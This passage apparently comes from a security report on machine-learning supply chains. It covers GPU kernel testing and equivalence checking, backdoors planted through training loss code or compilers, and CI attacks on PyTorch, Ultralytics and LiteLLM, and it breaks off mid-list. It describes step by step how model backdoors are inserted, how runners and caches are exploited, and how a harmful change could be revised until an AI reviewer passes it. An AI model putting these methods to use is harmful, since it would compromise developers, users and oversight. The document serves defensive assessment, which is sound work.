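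*The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) reports an AI-written kernel that left out half of a sum. The next operation turns any strongly negative number into almost zero, and with ordinary random inputs both the correct sum and the half-sum were strongly negative, so the outputs were nearly the same. In a simulation of 400,000 outputs, the largest error was 0.0005, below the 0.01 that the test allowed.

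### How long an accidental fault can last

In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three overlapping faults that had made Claude's answers worse. InfoQ (2025) reported that one was a latent bug in XLA's compiler for TPUs. It affected approximate top-k, a fast way to find the most likely next words, and degraded some of Claude Haiku 3.5's answers for almost two weeks. Another fault, a wrong setting on TPU servers, corrupted some of Claude Sonnet 4's answers between 25 August and 2 September. The third sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of Sonnet 4's requests in the worst hour.

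The XLA fault lasted almost two weeks, even though Claude's users could see the bad answers and complain. That doesn't include the time the bug was in the compiler before anything triggered it. A training run has no users, so a subtle fault there could easily last longer, and one designed to stay hidden could last longer still. This is only one case, though, and the faults were harder to find because they overlapped.

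### What Linux's reviewers caught

The best-known experiment on getting flaws past reviewers targeted the Linux kernel. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent its maintainers small patches under false names. Each patch appeared to fix a minor problem but was meant to create a use-after-free bug, in which a program uses memory it has already released. In *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, Wu and Lu called these patches "hypocrite commits" and concluded that the method was practical.

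The emails don't support that conclusion. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, in its *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021), found that maintainers had spotted the fault in all three invalid patches. They accepted a fourth, which was correct because the researchers had misunderstood the code they were trying to break. The researchers at the University of Minnesota (2021), who had already withdrawn the paper, agreed in their reply that one of the four patches was valid.

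Three patches are too few to show that reviewers are reliable, and Wu and Lu's historical data are less reassuring. They collected use-after-free bugs from 2015 to 2020 and calculated the share that maintainers caught in review instead of merging. Maintainers caught 56.6% of ordinary cases but 19.4% of bugs involving concurrency, where the result depends on the timing of several threads. The true rates are probably lower because some merged bugs are still undiscovered. One plausible-looking fix left a vulnerability in Linux for five years.

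The board also rechecked 435 earlier commits connected with the university, most of them genuine attempts to fix bugs. It classed 39 as incorrect and found another 25 that other developers had since corrected, so about one in seven had passed review with a mistake.

GPU kernels run thousands of threads at once, so the rate for concurrency is more relevant, although a wrong number is a different kind of fault from a use-after-free bug. Megatron-LM's developers have fixed races in two of its kernels, where threads used the same memory without waiting for one another. If two reviewers each independently caught 19.4% of such bugs, both would still miss 65% of them. In practice the second reviewer would probably add even less, because the same code tends to confuse different experts.

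### Backdoors in training code and compilers

An attacker who can change only the training code can still plant a backdoor. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov demonstrated this in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) by altering the code that calculates the loss, the measure of how wrong a model's predictions are. The attacker in their experiments never saw the training data or the finished model. The models kept high accuracy on their normal task while also learning a hidden one. One model that counted the faces in a picture could also identify particular people, and another rated every review containing a certain name as positive.

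When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did their research, the tests in three popular repositories built on PyTorch checked only the shape of the loss, not its value. They concluded that human review was the only defence against malicious code in open-source frameworks. Their models were small by current standards, and those projects may have better tests now. Reviewers have a reasonable chance of catching this attack because the malicious code is visible in the source. The extra computation it needs also slows training, and a small delay was enough to expose the backdoor in xz.

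Reviewers have less to find when a backdoor appears during compilation. Most existing defences examine a model's weights, design or training, or test it from the outside, and *ImpNet* concludes that none of them reliably stops a malicious compiler. Reviewing the compiler's code wouldn't help against the attack in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, which works with compilers that haven't been tampered with and relies on small numerical differences of the kind that tolerances are meant to allow. *ImpNet* mentions that compiling a model for training can also be attacked, but its experiments don't cover this.

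### Better tests

Comparing a kernel with a slow reference takes little effort, and nearly all projects do it, but it misses many bugs. Vu and Tan checked 2,408 kernels from 41 repositories with a more powerful method and found 82 bugs, 76 of them previously unknown. They estimate that even an ideal comparison with a reference could have found only 47. Some of the faulty kernels read uninitialized memory, which often happens to contain zeros during a test. Others write outside their own output, where the test doesn't check. Nvidia's tool for finding memory errors and races caught 18 of the 82.

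Developers could replace the fixed tolerance with one they calculate for each value. Shi's program, numoracle, uses a high-precision reference and a list of the places where the kernel should round to work out which results a correct kernel could produce. On one GPU it caught 116 of 124 faults that Shi had planted, while four fixed tolerances caught between 59 and 83. It raised no false alarms in the main tests, which included 33,960 correct runs on each of two GPUs.

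A check like this should also expose the 0.05% bias quickly. If a kernel calculates in 32-bit precision and rounds to bfloat16 only at the end, nearly every output has just one acceptable value. The bias would push roughly a tenth of the outputs to the next number up, so checking a few dozen should reveal it. But somebody has to write a reference and a list of roundings for every kernel, and Shi's tests covered only 13 operations.

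Another improvement is to check intermediate results. *MKEvolve* (2026) checks each one against a tolerance based on 20 correct runs, because later steps can partly absorb an earlier step's error. This would probably have caught the missing half of the sum in Biberstein and colleagues' example, where the error was large until the next operation shrank it.

Testing more kinds of random input helps a little. *Measuring the Checker* (2026) studied a stricter version of KernelBench, a benchmark for AI-written kernels. Four extra kinds of input improved its results by 4.0 percentage points, and a tighter tolerance added 4.5. The extra inputs were rescaled versions of the originals, so they couldn't reveal faults that depend on a tensor's shape or on how the kernel looks up its elements.

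AI-written kernels give some idea of what happens when code is written to pass a test. Biberstein and colleagues found bugs in 600 of 6,988 AI-written kernels that had passed KernelBench's comparison. Many were near-copies of one another, so the 600 are not independent mistakes. In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026), 39.5% of a collection of accepted kernels failed checks that involve no tolerance, such as whether the kernel gives the same answer twice. When a project's tests are public, an attacker, like these AI models, can keep revising a kernel until it passes.

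Developers can also run the same training step on two kinds of chip. If the results differ by more than rounding would explain, one chip's compiler or libraries may have a fault. But a fault in code that both chips run, such as a loss function written in PyTorch, produces the same wrong answer on both. Comparing several generations of one company's chips is less useful. Driscoll and colleagues found a kernel that read beyond the end of an array without causing an error on any of the three generations of Nvidia GPUs they tried.

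Using several kinds of chips can even make a fault harder to diagnose. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips, and each of the 2025 faults caused different symptoms on different platforms. According to InfoQ, the mixture of reports didn't point to a single cause. Comparing two chips works best when engineers give both the same weights and data and check the results after one step, before small differences grow.

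### Proving that two kernels agree

An equivalence checker runs a kernel on symbols instead of numbers. If one kernel computes (*x* + *y*)² and another computes *x*² + 2*xy* + *y*², the checker subtracts one formula from the other and gets zero. The kernels therefore match for every input, including any secret trigger.

Driscoll and colleagues' checker, Volta, proved that fast kernels for matrix multiplication, convolution and attention match simple versions. Volta compared the formulas for each kernel in less than three minutes. AI models wrote some of the kernels, including three by Anthropic's Claude Code.

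These checkers treat numbers as exact, so they ignore rounding error but also miss sabotage that works through rounding. For example, a kernel that always rounds towards zero makes bfloat16 results up to 0.8% too small, which PyTorch's default tolerance accepts. The table compares three checks on four possible changes:

| Harmful change | Default tolerance | Average of signed errors | Equivalence checker |
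|---|---|---|---|
| Every result is 0.05% too large | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| The kernel always rounds towards zero | Misses it | Catches it | Misses it |
| A secret input pattern changes the result | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it, if it can handle the kernel |
| Nvidia's assembler adds such a trigger | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

The last row follows from where the checkers work. They read PTX, so they never see what Nvidia's closed assembler adds afterwards.

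These tools also can't check many kernels. Volta requires the size of every tensor in advance and rejects kernels whose branches depend on the data. It doesn't support square roots, which are common in normalization, and it found only 9 of Vu and Tan's 82 bugs. Biberstein and colleagues' checker, Dirigo, couldn't handle 1,872 of the 6,988 AI-written kernels and ran out of time on another 1,175. It proved 1,646 correct at every output. A project using such a checker would have to review unsupported kernels more closely, or attackers could submit kernels that the checker doesn't support.

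A proof that a fast kernel matches a simple reference kernel is useful only if the reference is correct. If the same pull request changes both, they can match and both be wrong. Reference code changes much less often than fast kernels, so a project could reasonably require more approvals for changes to it.

### AI reviewers

AI models appeal to projects short of reviewers because they can read every change to a long kernel without getting tired. Driscoll and colleagues mention that some companies that generate kernels with AI already combine tests, program analysis and review by AI agents. None of these methods gives a formal guarantee. The studies above measure tests and equivalence checkers, so they don't show how often an AI reviewer would catch deliberate sabotage.

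Attackers may be able to use the same model that the project uses to review code. They could then test a harmful change privately and keep rewriting it until it passes. A human reviewer would probably become suspicious after several attempts, but a model that starts afresh each time has no record of the earlier ones. If the same model also wrote the kernel, its review may miss its own mistakes.

An AI reviewer is more useful when other people can check its output. If it suspects a kernel, it can produce an input on which the kernel and the reference implementation disagree, and a maintainer can run both to confirm the disagreement. If it thinks the kernel is correct, it can write a proof for a separate program to verify. Biberstein and colleagues describe ProofWright, a system in which a language model writes proofs that a CUDA kernel matches PyTorch, though so far it handles only some of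 KernelBench's simplest tasks. With a verified proof, a maintainer doesn't have to trust the model's judgement, but still has to check that the proof is about the right calculation.

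## Checking the build and test servers

A project's CI servers run code that strangers have just submitted, so an attacker can reach them without earning anyone's trust. Many projects also publish their releases through CI, which requires passwords or access tokens. If a stranger's code can read those secrets, or alter a file that goes into a release, the attacker can publish a malicious version without any maintainer approving a change.

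GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, runs a project's jobs from workflows, which are files that list what to run and which events start it. By default, GitHub keeps strangers' jobs apart from trusted ones. According to Apache, a workflow that an outsider starts by opening an ordinary pull request gets no secrets and can only read the repository. GitHub's own machines are also clean at the start of each job, and GitHub destroys them afterwards.

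*One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All* (Khan, 2023) explains how self-hosted runners undo much of this separation. By default, a self-hosted runner stays on between jobs, so a program left behind by one pull request can read the secrets of the next trusted job. The pull request can also edit the workflow file to choose the machine it runs on. GitHub therefore recommends self-hosted runners only for private projects, but in 2023 it was using them in the public repository where it prepares its CI machines. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, became a known contributor there by correcting a single character. He then had access to one of GitHub's internal build machines for five days. GitHub paid him $20,000.

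### How two researchers reached PyTorch's releases

Khan and his colleague John Stawinski looked for other projects with the same weakness and found it at PyTorch in the summer of 2023. They began by correcting a typo in a documentation file. Under GitHub's default setting, outsiders need approval to run workflows only until the project has merged one of their changes. PyTorch had about 3,500 contributors, and the setting let any of their accounts run code on its test machines without approval.

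The two then opened a draft pull request that ran their program on three self-hosted runners. These machines kept running between jobs, so the program stayed active after the tests had finished. When a trusted job arrived on one of them, they copied the access token GitHub had issued for that job, which gave write access to the repository. They used the token to delete the logs of their own jobs and, to prove they had access, to add Stawinski's name to the title of the PyTorch 2.0.1 release. They could also have attached a malicious file to the release page.

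The stolen token also let Khan and Stawinski start a different workflow with their own code in it, and that workflow held two long-lived tokens for PyTorch's bot accounts. These were among PyTorch's most valuable secrets, and they were not on the self-hosted machines. The workflow ran on one of GitHub's clean machines, but that didn't protect the tokens, because they were present while Khan and Stawinski's code was running.

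The bots' tokens gave access to more than 93 repositories. One bot could have proposed a change to PyTorch, another could have approved it, and the merge bot could have merged it. Khan and Stawinski didn't try this, but earlier pull requests suggested it would work. They also obtained keys for uploading PyTorch releases to Amazon's cloud storage, though they didn't know which users downloaded PyTorch from there. Praetorian, the security company where both men worked, says this access was enough to add code directly to PyTorch's main branch and upload malicious releases.

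They reported the problem to Meta on 9 August 2023. In October, Meta said it considered the problem mitigated, but they disagreed. In December, Meta paid them $5,000, plus 10% because the payment was late. PyTorch had already been warned that year, when another researcher, Marcus Young, earned $10,000 for running code on one of its runners. The simplest fix would have been to require approval for every outsider's workflow. PyTorch chose other controls at first, but its later policy requires approval for everyone who is not a project member.

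### TensorFlow and DeepSpeed

Khan and Stawinski found that compromising releases of TensorFlow, Google's older machine-learning framework, would take fewer steps. Praetorian's *TensorFlow Supply Chain Compromise via Self-Hosted Runner Attack* describes a persistent machine that ran tests without approval on pull requests from earlier contributors. The same machine ran the job that uploaded some of TensorFlow's wheels to PyPI, which required a token. An attacker could have waited on the machine for that token and then used it to publish a wheel directly.

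The two didn't carry out this attack because it might have disrupted Google's systems, so the evidence is weaker than for PyTorch. But most of the steps had worked there, and Google accepted that the reported flaw was critical. Later that August, it began requiring approval for all outside pull requests. It also made the tokens on self-hosted machines read-only, so an attacker who got past a careless approver would gain much less.

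The pair also found a vulnerable self-hosted runner in the DeepSpeed project, which Microsoft ran at the time. The project has since left Microsoft, so any fix made in 2023 is poor evidence about its current settings.

Machine-learning projects are especially likely to have this problem. As Praetorian points out, their tests often need more computing power than GitHub's machines offer, so the projects connect their own.

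### Ultralytics: a clean repository and a malicious package

Nobody is known to have used the PyTorch flaw maliciously, but criminals used a similar one in December 2024 against Ultralytics, a company whose Python package for recognising objects in images is widely used. One of its workflows ran with the project's own permissions whenever anyone opened a pull request, and it copied the contributor's branch name into a script without checking it. An attacker could therefore put a command in the branch name, and the script would run it.

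Khan had reported this flaw on 14 August 2024, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024). Ultralytics fixed it the same day and accidentally brought it back ten days later.

On 4 December the attacker opened two pull requests with such branch names. The resulting code altered the project's build cache, the files that CI keeps to speed up the next run. The release workflow later loaded the altered files and packed them into version 8.3.41, which appeared on PyPI less than an hour after the second pull request. The source code on GitHub looked clean because nobody had merged anything malicious. Gooding (2024), in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*, reports that the attack was discovered after users noticed that the package differed from the code on GitHub.

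The attacker got four malicious versions onto PyPI:

| Version | How it was published | Time on PyPI |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | Ultralytics' own release workflow | 12 hours 24 minutes |
| 8.3.42 | Ultralytics' own release workflow | 1 hour |
| 8.3.45 | Direct upload by the attacker | 8 hours 27 minutes |
| 8.3.46 | Direct upload by the attacker | 7 hours 42 minutes |

Users could install a malicious version for a total of nearly 22 hours in less than three days, counting the overlap between 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 once. The company's founder, Glenn Jocher, started the release of 8.3.42 himself a few hours after 8.3.41 was taken down. He evidently hadn't yet found the altered cache.

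Signed build records helped investigators tell the two methods apart. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the records for the first round pointed to the official workflow, so the malicious code had to be in the source or enter during the build. That led the investigators to the cache. Versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 had no such records, and no activity in the repository matched them. The attacker had uploaded them with a PyPI token that the workflow could still access.

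Ultralytics no longer needed that token because it had already switched to trusted publishing, in which PyPI accepts a short-lived token issued to one named workflow instead of a stored password. The old token may have been left over from before the switch, and PyPI allowed both methods at the same time.

The malicious versions mined cryptocurrency, which uses so much processing power that Google's Colab service began blocking users' accounts. The first complaint came less than three hours after the release. A program that copied a user's cloud keys and then stopped would have been far harder to notice.

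SC Media reported that Jocher promised a full security audit. According to the release notes for version 8.3.48, Ultralytics then split checking, building and publishing into separate jobs. This keeps permission to publish away from most of the code that CI runs, but if the build job loads a cache, it could still load an altered one.

### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

GitHub has observed that attackers increasingly use CI to steal secrets, which let them publish malicious packages from their own machines and break into more projects. In September 2025, for example, attackers altered the workflows of many projects to send out the PyPI tokens stored there. PyPI's *Token Exfiltration Campaign via GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) reports that the attackers got some of the tokens but apparently never used them on PyPI, which has since cancelled them.

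*GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (Nesbitt, 2026) lists ten compromises between November 2024 and May 2026, six of which led to malicious packages on PyPI. Five of those six happened between March and May 2026, and several involved AI software.

Attackers compromised LiteLLM, a library for calling many companies' models, through Trivy, a program that LiteLLM's CI used to scan software for known flaws. They had stolen tokens from Trivy's own CI and used them to redirect 75 of the 76 version labels that other projects use to refer to Trivy. Through Trivy they obtained LiteLLM's PyPI token and published a malicious version of the library. Larson (2026), in *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*, counts 119,000 downloads before PyPI blocked it.

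In May, attackers again used an altered cache, against the mistralai package from the AI company Mistral and guardrails-ai, which checks the output of language models. According to Nesbitt, a workflow ran the attacker's code, which altered a cache that the publishing workflow then loaded. The code could then take the publishing job's short-lived identity token from memory. Trusted publishing didn't help, because PyPI received a genuine token from the right workflow.

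The incident closest to a training run affected Lightning, a library that organises PyTorch training loops. On 30 April 2026 its developers warned that some released versions contained code that seemed to steal login details. Their advisory, in OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), still gave no root cause when they last updated it on 12 May.

The attacker probably did not get in through the project's continuous integration (CI) system. Snyk's *Lightning PyPI Compromise* notes that the official workflow tried and failed to publish version 2.6.2 in March. In April a user was still asking where that version was, and the attacker then published a malicious package under the same number. Safety's *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise* found that the malicious files came from a machine with a different version of Python than the official workflow uses. It also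 found that two related packages got no new release, although the official workflow publishes all three within seconds of each other.

Nesbitt blames a leaked long-lived token and thinks trusted publishing alone would have stopped the attack. Safety is more cautious, because a stolen account or a hacked laptop would have left the same traces. But Lightning kept a long-lived PyPI token in its CI settings, so a successful CI attack would have had the same result.

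### How PyTorch protects its CI now

PyTorch moved its CI to the Linux Foundation in September 2024 and is extending it to several cloud providers, according to PyTorch's *Working Groups*. With several providers, an outage or price rise at one matters less. But the project needs separate accounts and machine images for each provider, so it has more to secure.

PyTorch's *Document CI/CD security philosophy* added a security policy meant to limit what attackers can gain from a test machine, on the assumption that they will sometimes get onto one. Besides keeping secrets off the persistent runners, the project merges changes only on fresh machines, so that a leftover program can't steal the merge bot's credentials. Nobody can reassign the labels on the test containers' images, so a malicious pull request can't replace an image that other jobs already use.

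PyTorch's policy is to treat the build cache its tests share as something an attacker could corrupt. Programs built during testing must never run where they could access secrets, and must never be released to users. Release builds don't use this cache, a rule that would have blocked the method used against Ultralytics. Upload jobs can start only from protected branches. PyTorch also keeps its binaries off GitHub's release pages, because anyone who can write to the repository can replace files there, as Khan and Stawinski could have done in 2023.

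These rules protect releases better than they protect test results. An attacker with a program on a persistent runner, or a corrupted file in the shared cache, might make a harmful change pass tests that it should fail. The change would then meet the merge bot's requirement for passing checks, though a maintainer would still have to approve it. The policy is also only a statement of intent, so an outsider needs logs and workflow files to find out whether PyTorch follows it.

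In 2026 the PyTorch Foundation introduced a relay that lets other projects test PyTorch changes on their own machines and report the results. It uses short-lived identity tokens, so these projects don't have to store a password that could be stolen. But the sample workflow refers to PyTorch's reporting code by branch, so it always runs the newest version. Anyone who could change that branch could run code in the CI of every project that copied the sample. The sample job can also request identity tokens while it runs the tests, so malicious test code could probably send PyTorch a false result.

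### A checklist for assessors

Most CI weaknesses leave traces that anyone can look up, because a public project's workflow files and recent logs are usually public too.

| Question | Safe answer | How a failure shows from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start a job? | Members, and outsiders after approval | An outsider's pull request ran on a self-hosted machine, and nobody had approved it |
| Does the project wipe machines after use? | Every job gets a new machine | The same machine name recurs in the logs, or a job starts by clearing out an earlier copy of the code |
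| Which secrets does each job hold? | None for tests; only the right to upload for the publishing job | Workflow files name the secrets, and logs list what each job's token may do |
| Do tests and releases share machines or caches? | No | Both kinds of job ran on a machine of the same name, or the release workflow loads a cache |
| Are third-party actions pinned? | Yes, each to one exact commit | Workflow files refer to them by a version label or a branch |

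The first question covers more than pull requests. In April 2026, a two-day-old account left a comment on elementary-data, a data-monitoring tool, and ten minutes later a malicious release was on PyPI. The project had a workflow that ran on every new comment and copied the comment's text into a script, much as Ultralytics' workflow had done with branch names. An assessor should list every event that starts a workflow and check which ones a stranger can trigger.

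Approval protects the servers only if the approver checks the change carefully. OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* recommends reviewing each outside contributor's change before approving its workflow, and running the job on a machine that the project destroys afterwards. PyTorch's reviewers are already short of time, so an approver may read the workflow files but skip the test code, which runs on the same machine. Regular contributors with write access need no approval, so anyone who steals one of their accounts can start jobs immediately.

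Projects are most careless with secrets and permissions. In May 2026, Nesbitt scanned the repositories behind PyPI's packages. About two thirds of the repositories with workflows had at least one workflow that didn't limit its token's permissions. In repositories created before February 2023, such a token can change the code by default. About 44,000 repositories still appeared to keep a long-lived PyPI token. The scan also found 1,348 repositories with both a risky trigger and a cache that a release job shares with less trusted jobs, the combination exploited in the May attacks.

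An action is a ready-made step that a workflow loads from another repository. Whoever controls that repository can move a version label to different code, and every workflow that uses the label runs the new code the next time it starts. In March 2025, attackers did this to the popular action tj-actions/changed-files and exposed secrets from about 23,000 repositories. GitHub recommends pinning actions to a commit's hash, which identifies exact code. But 91% of the repositories in Nesbitt's scan that used third-party actions left at least one unpinned, and 336 packages still used a movable label for tj-actions a year after the attack.

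Pinning also leaves a gap, because a pinned action can load other actions by label or download programs while it runs. cibuildwheel, which builds wheels in about 2,700 publishing workflows, fetches software from seven sites without checking hashes. To close this gap, an assessor has to check what the action does as well as the line that names it.

Public evidence can overstate or understate the danger. A scan of workflow files overstates it because the scan misses protections in a project's private settings, such as a rule that a second person must approve each release. Logs can make a project look safer than it is because an attacker with the right token can delete them, as Khan did at GitHub and again, with Stawinski, at PyTorch. If the project cooperates, an assessor should ask for records that CI jobs can't erase.

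The answers also go out of date quickly. Ultralytics' flaw returned ten days after it was repaired. Nesbitt scanned PyPI's most important packages three times in spring 2026 and found that the number of weaknesses fell by about 15% after two well-publicised attacks, then stopped falling. A project can run such a scan automatically on every change and block those that fail, so that it doesn't depend on news of attacks to prompt fixes.

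A developer that builds PyTorch from source needs to ask the same questions about its own CI. Its build servers regularly run new upstream code and may also hold keys to the storage or cluster used for training. An attacker who gets a harmful change into PyTorch's source could therefore run code on those servers before a training run starts.

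## Checking the packages that users install

A developer that compiles PyTorch itself must protect its build server, while everyone else installs precompiled wheels and needs to know whether the file they receive is the one the project meant to publish. Reading the source code isn't enough to establish this, because in at least three of the attacks below, the malicious code never appeared on the main branch of the project's repository.

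### How PyTorch and JAX publish their wheels

Each PyTorch wheel is built for one operating system, one version of Python and one kind of chip. A release therefore consists of dozens of wheels, and people who test some of them can miss a fault in another. For version 2.7, in spring 2025, PyTorch offered testers CPU builds for Windows, Linux and macOS, and builds for three versions of CUDA on Windows and Linux. Those nine combinations, each built for five versions of Python, make 45 wheels, not counting the builds for AMD's and Intel's GPUs.

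Most of the CUDA variants are available only from PyTorch's own download site, because PyPI isn't set up to offer several variants of the same version. On Linux, the standard wheel specifies exact versions of Nvidia's packages, which Python's installer, pip, downloads separately. On Windows, the CUDA wheels contain Nvidia's files. Checking the PyTorch wheel therefore covers Nvidia's cuDNN library on Windows but not on Linux.

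JAX is split into more packages. A user with an Nvidia GPU gets jax, jaxlib, Google's plugins and Nvidia's libraries as separate packages, while a TPU user gets libtpu. In JAX's 2025 releases, the plugin set a minimum version for most of Nvidia's libraries instead of an exact one, so two people who installed the same version of JAX a month apart could end up with different versions of cuDNN.

The right to publish packages is separate from the right to merge code, so merge_rules doesn't show who can publish. The release scripts in PyTorch 2.6, from early 2025, require access to the project's Amazon cloud account and its PyPI projects. Google's organisation on PyPI controls the JAX packages.

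A PyTorch script downloads the finished wheels from the project's own site and uploads them to PyPI. Someone who could replace a wheel on the project's site before the upload might get the replacement onto both sites. The script also runs another program that modifies wheels whose version number ends in a suffix, such as the name of a CUDA variant. The copies on the two sites can therefore have different hashes even when the compiled code is identical, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering.

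Packages on PyPI are harder to tamper with after release, because PyPI never accepts a second file with the same name. PyTorch's release instructions warn engineers that they can upload a release there only once. An attacker with a stolen upload token can publish a new version but can't replace an old wheel.

### Hashes, signatures, attestations and rebuilds

The easiest check is to compare hashes. A lock file records the hash of every package an application needs, and the installer rejects any file that doesn't match. A match proves that the file is identical to the one recorded earlier, but not that the earlier file was safe. PyPI lists a hash for every file, so this check works for PyTorch, JAX and Nvidia's packages.

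Recording only version numbers is weaker than also recording hashes. PyPI's incident report on LiteLLM points out that "pip freeze", a command that lists installed packages, leaves out the hashes. Until the summer of 2026, an attacker with a stolen token could have added a new file to a release that was years old, and people who had fixed the version number might have installed it. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to a July post on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026). PyPI knew of no attacker who had added files to old releases this way.

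The next check is the signature, which proves that someone with a particular key signed the file. It protects users only if attackers don't have the key, and Jia Tan had the one for xz. PyPI used to accept PGP signatures, an old format for which each maintainer keeps a personal key. PyPI (2024) reviewed these signatures and found many that neither it nor users could verify. It had already stopped accepting them in 2023, so someone who installs PyTorch or JAX from PyPI has no traditional signature to check.

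PyPI's replacement is the provenance attestation. Willison's attestation for one of his own packages identifies the file's hash and the GitHub repository and workflow that published it, and links to a public log with the exact commit. PyPI verifies each attestation at upload and rejects invalid ones. A user still has to know which repository to expect, because attackers can get valid attestations for packages from their own repositories.

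Only 17% of the files uploaded in 2025 had an attestation, according to PyPI (2025), and pip didn't check attestations that year. The 2.6 scripts suggest that a release engineer uploads PyTorch's wheels with a stored password, which wouldn't produce an attestation by default. PyPI's page for each file shows whether the file has one, so an assessor can look this up for the PyTorch and JAX files a developer uses.

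The most demanding check is to rebuild the package from source and compare the result with the published wheel. Only this check can reveal code in the wheel that isn't in the source. Google's OSS Rebuild does this for popular packages and ignores harmless differences, such as how the archive was compressed. In July 2025, Willison counted 5,028 PyPI packages in OSS Rebuild's results.

The jax wheel is easy to rebuild exactly because it contains only Python code. jaxlib and PyTorch are much harder, because a slightly different compiler or setting changes the machine code throughout. Both projects publish build instructions, so a large developer may find it simpler to use its own build than to prove that the public one matches. Neither approach would expose a backdoor added by Nvidia's closed assembler, because the public build and the developer's own build would both contain it.

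### Trusted publishing and SLSA

Trusted publishing lets maintainers upload packages without a long-lived password. A maintainer first tells PyPI which repository and workflow may publish the package. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token, which PyPI checks and exchanges for an upload token that expires within 15 minutes. By the end of 2025, more than 50,000 projects used this method. Those that also use the standard GitHub action for publishing produce attestations by default, according to Sigstore, the signing project behind them.

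The method protects against a thief who finds an old token, but not against someone who can tamper with what the workflow runs, as the attackers did to mistralai in May.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a scale that began at Google. It rates how much a user can rely on the record of a build:

| Build level | What the project must do | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
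| 0 | Nothing | Replace the package without leaving a false record |
| 1 | Publish a record of how it built the package | Forge the record |
| 2 | Build on a hosted service that signs the record | Interfere from another build, or steal the signing key during the build |
| 3 | Also isolate builds and keep the signing key out of their reach | Change the source code or the build instructions |

The altered cache at Ultralytics would have been impossible at level 3, which requires that one build can't add files to another's cache. PyTorch's policy of building releases on fresh machines without the shared cache meets part of this requirement. But users can't rely on even level 2 if the wheel comes without a signed record.

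A high build level doesn't show that the code is harmless. If a maintainer merges a backdoor, a level 3 build can include it and still produce an accurate record. In 2025 SLSA gained separate levels for source code, and the highest requires two people to review every change.

### A borrowed name: torchtriton

The attack that came closest to PyTorch itself exploited an unregistered package name and needed no stolen password. In December 2022, PyTorch's nightly builds, which it compiles every day for people who want the newest code, depended on a package called torchtriton. PyTorch kept the package on its own download site but had not registered the name on PyPI, so somebody else registered it there and uploaded a malicious package. Because pip checked both sites and gave PyPI priority, people who installed the nightly build for Linux between 25 and 30 December got the attacker's copy.

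The package collected environment variables, SSH keys and other files from the user's home directory. It sent them disguised as DNS queries, which computers use to look up internet addresses and many firewalls let through. PyTorch's stable releases were unaffected. The project renamed the dependency and registered the new name on PyPI as a placeholder.

An attestation wouldn't have helped much, since the attacker owned torchtriton on PyPI. A lock file would have helped, but people who install nightly builds want the newest versions. An assessor should list the packages a developer keeps on a private server and check who owns the same names on PyPI.

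### Stolen access: LiteLLM in March, and probably two others

The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM began with the hijacked Trivy scanner. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), describe three mistakes that let it spread. Every step of their CI ran in one shared environment, that environment always contained the passwords for publishing, and the CI fetched Trivy without specifying a version. The attackers used the stolen PyPI token to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI.

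The second version was worse than the first because it added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so it could steal passwords even if no program used LiteLLM. Many victims may not have known they had LiteLLM installed. Daniel Hnyk, whose analysis Willison cites, found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them would have accepted the malicious versions.

Sources disagree on how long the two versions were available. Dholakia and Jaff said about 40 minutes, but PyPI, which has the server records, later reported 2 hours 32 minutes. SOCRadar (2026) says an August analysis put the start of the exposure even earlier. Anyone searching old logs for infected machines should therefore use a wide time window.

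Direct upload is also the most likely explanation for the compromise of Microsoft's agent-framework, a library for building AI agents. Read (2026) notes in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* that the first malicious version, released on 17 November, had no matching tag on GitHub. It was published only as a wheel, whereas Microsoft normally also publishes a source archive and a companion package of the same version. Microsoft had not explained the cause by 22 November, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026).

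The damage may have been small. The thief had the stolen data sent to a free web service that stops recording after 100 requests, and Read found that it had recorded at most 50. At the package's usual rate, people would have downloaded it roughly 200 times in the 45 minutes it was available. But a single request could contain working keys to a company's cloud account, so Microsoft advised users to rebuild affected systems and replace their credentials, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026).

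The evidence also suggests that the Lightning attack did not go through the official release workflow. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* (2026) attributes it to a hijacked publisher account, though Lightning named no cause. The attacker published version 2.6.3 13 minutes after 2.6.2, with the same malicious code and a slightly different loader. Someone who saw a warning about 2.6.2 and upgraded to 2.6.3 would have installed the malware again. In its advisory, included in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), Lightning told users to go back to 2.6.1.

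### A genuine pipeline: LiteLLM in October

After March, LiteLLM followed most of the usual advice. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* lists trusted publishing, separate repositories for testing and releasing, and signed container images. An attacker still published another malicious version seven months later.

Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace it to a file that somebody at the company put in a public repository on 27 May. It contained the master key to an experimental system for running AI agents. The company noticed, removed the file and decided to cancel the exposed keys, but never cancelled this one. The attack then went as follows:

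1. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the agent system and found a GitHub token that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation.
2. With that token, they ran workflows that collected the tokens of two engineers.
3. On 21 October, they tried to make the release repository fetch its code from a lookalike of LiteLLM's repository. Nobody approved the change, so they used the owner's token to switch off the protection.
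4. They started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

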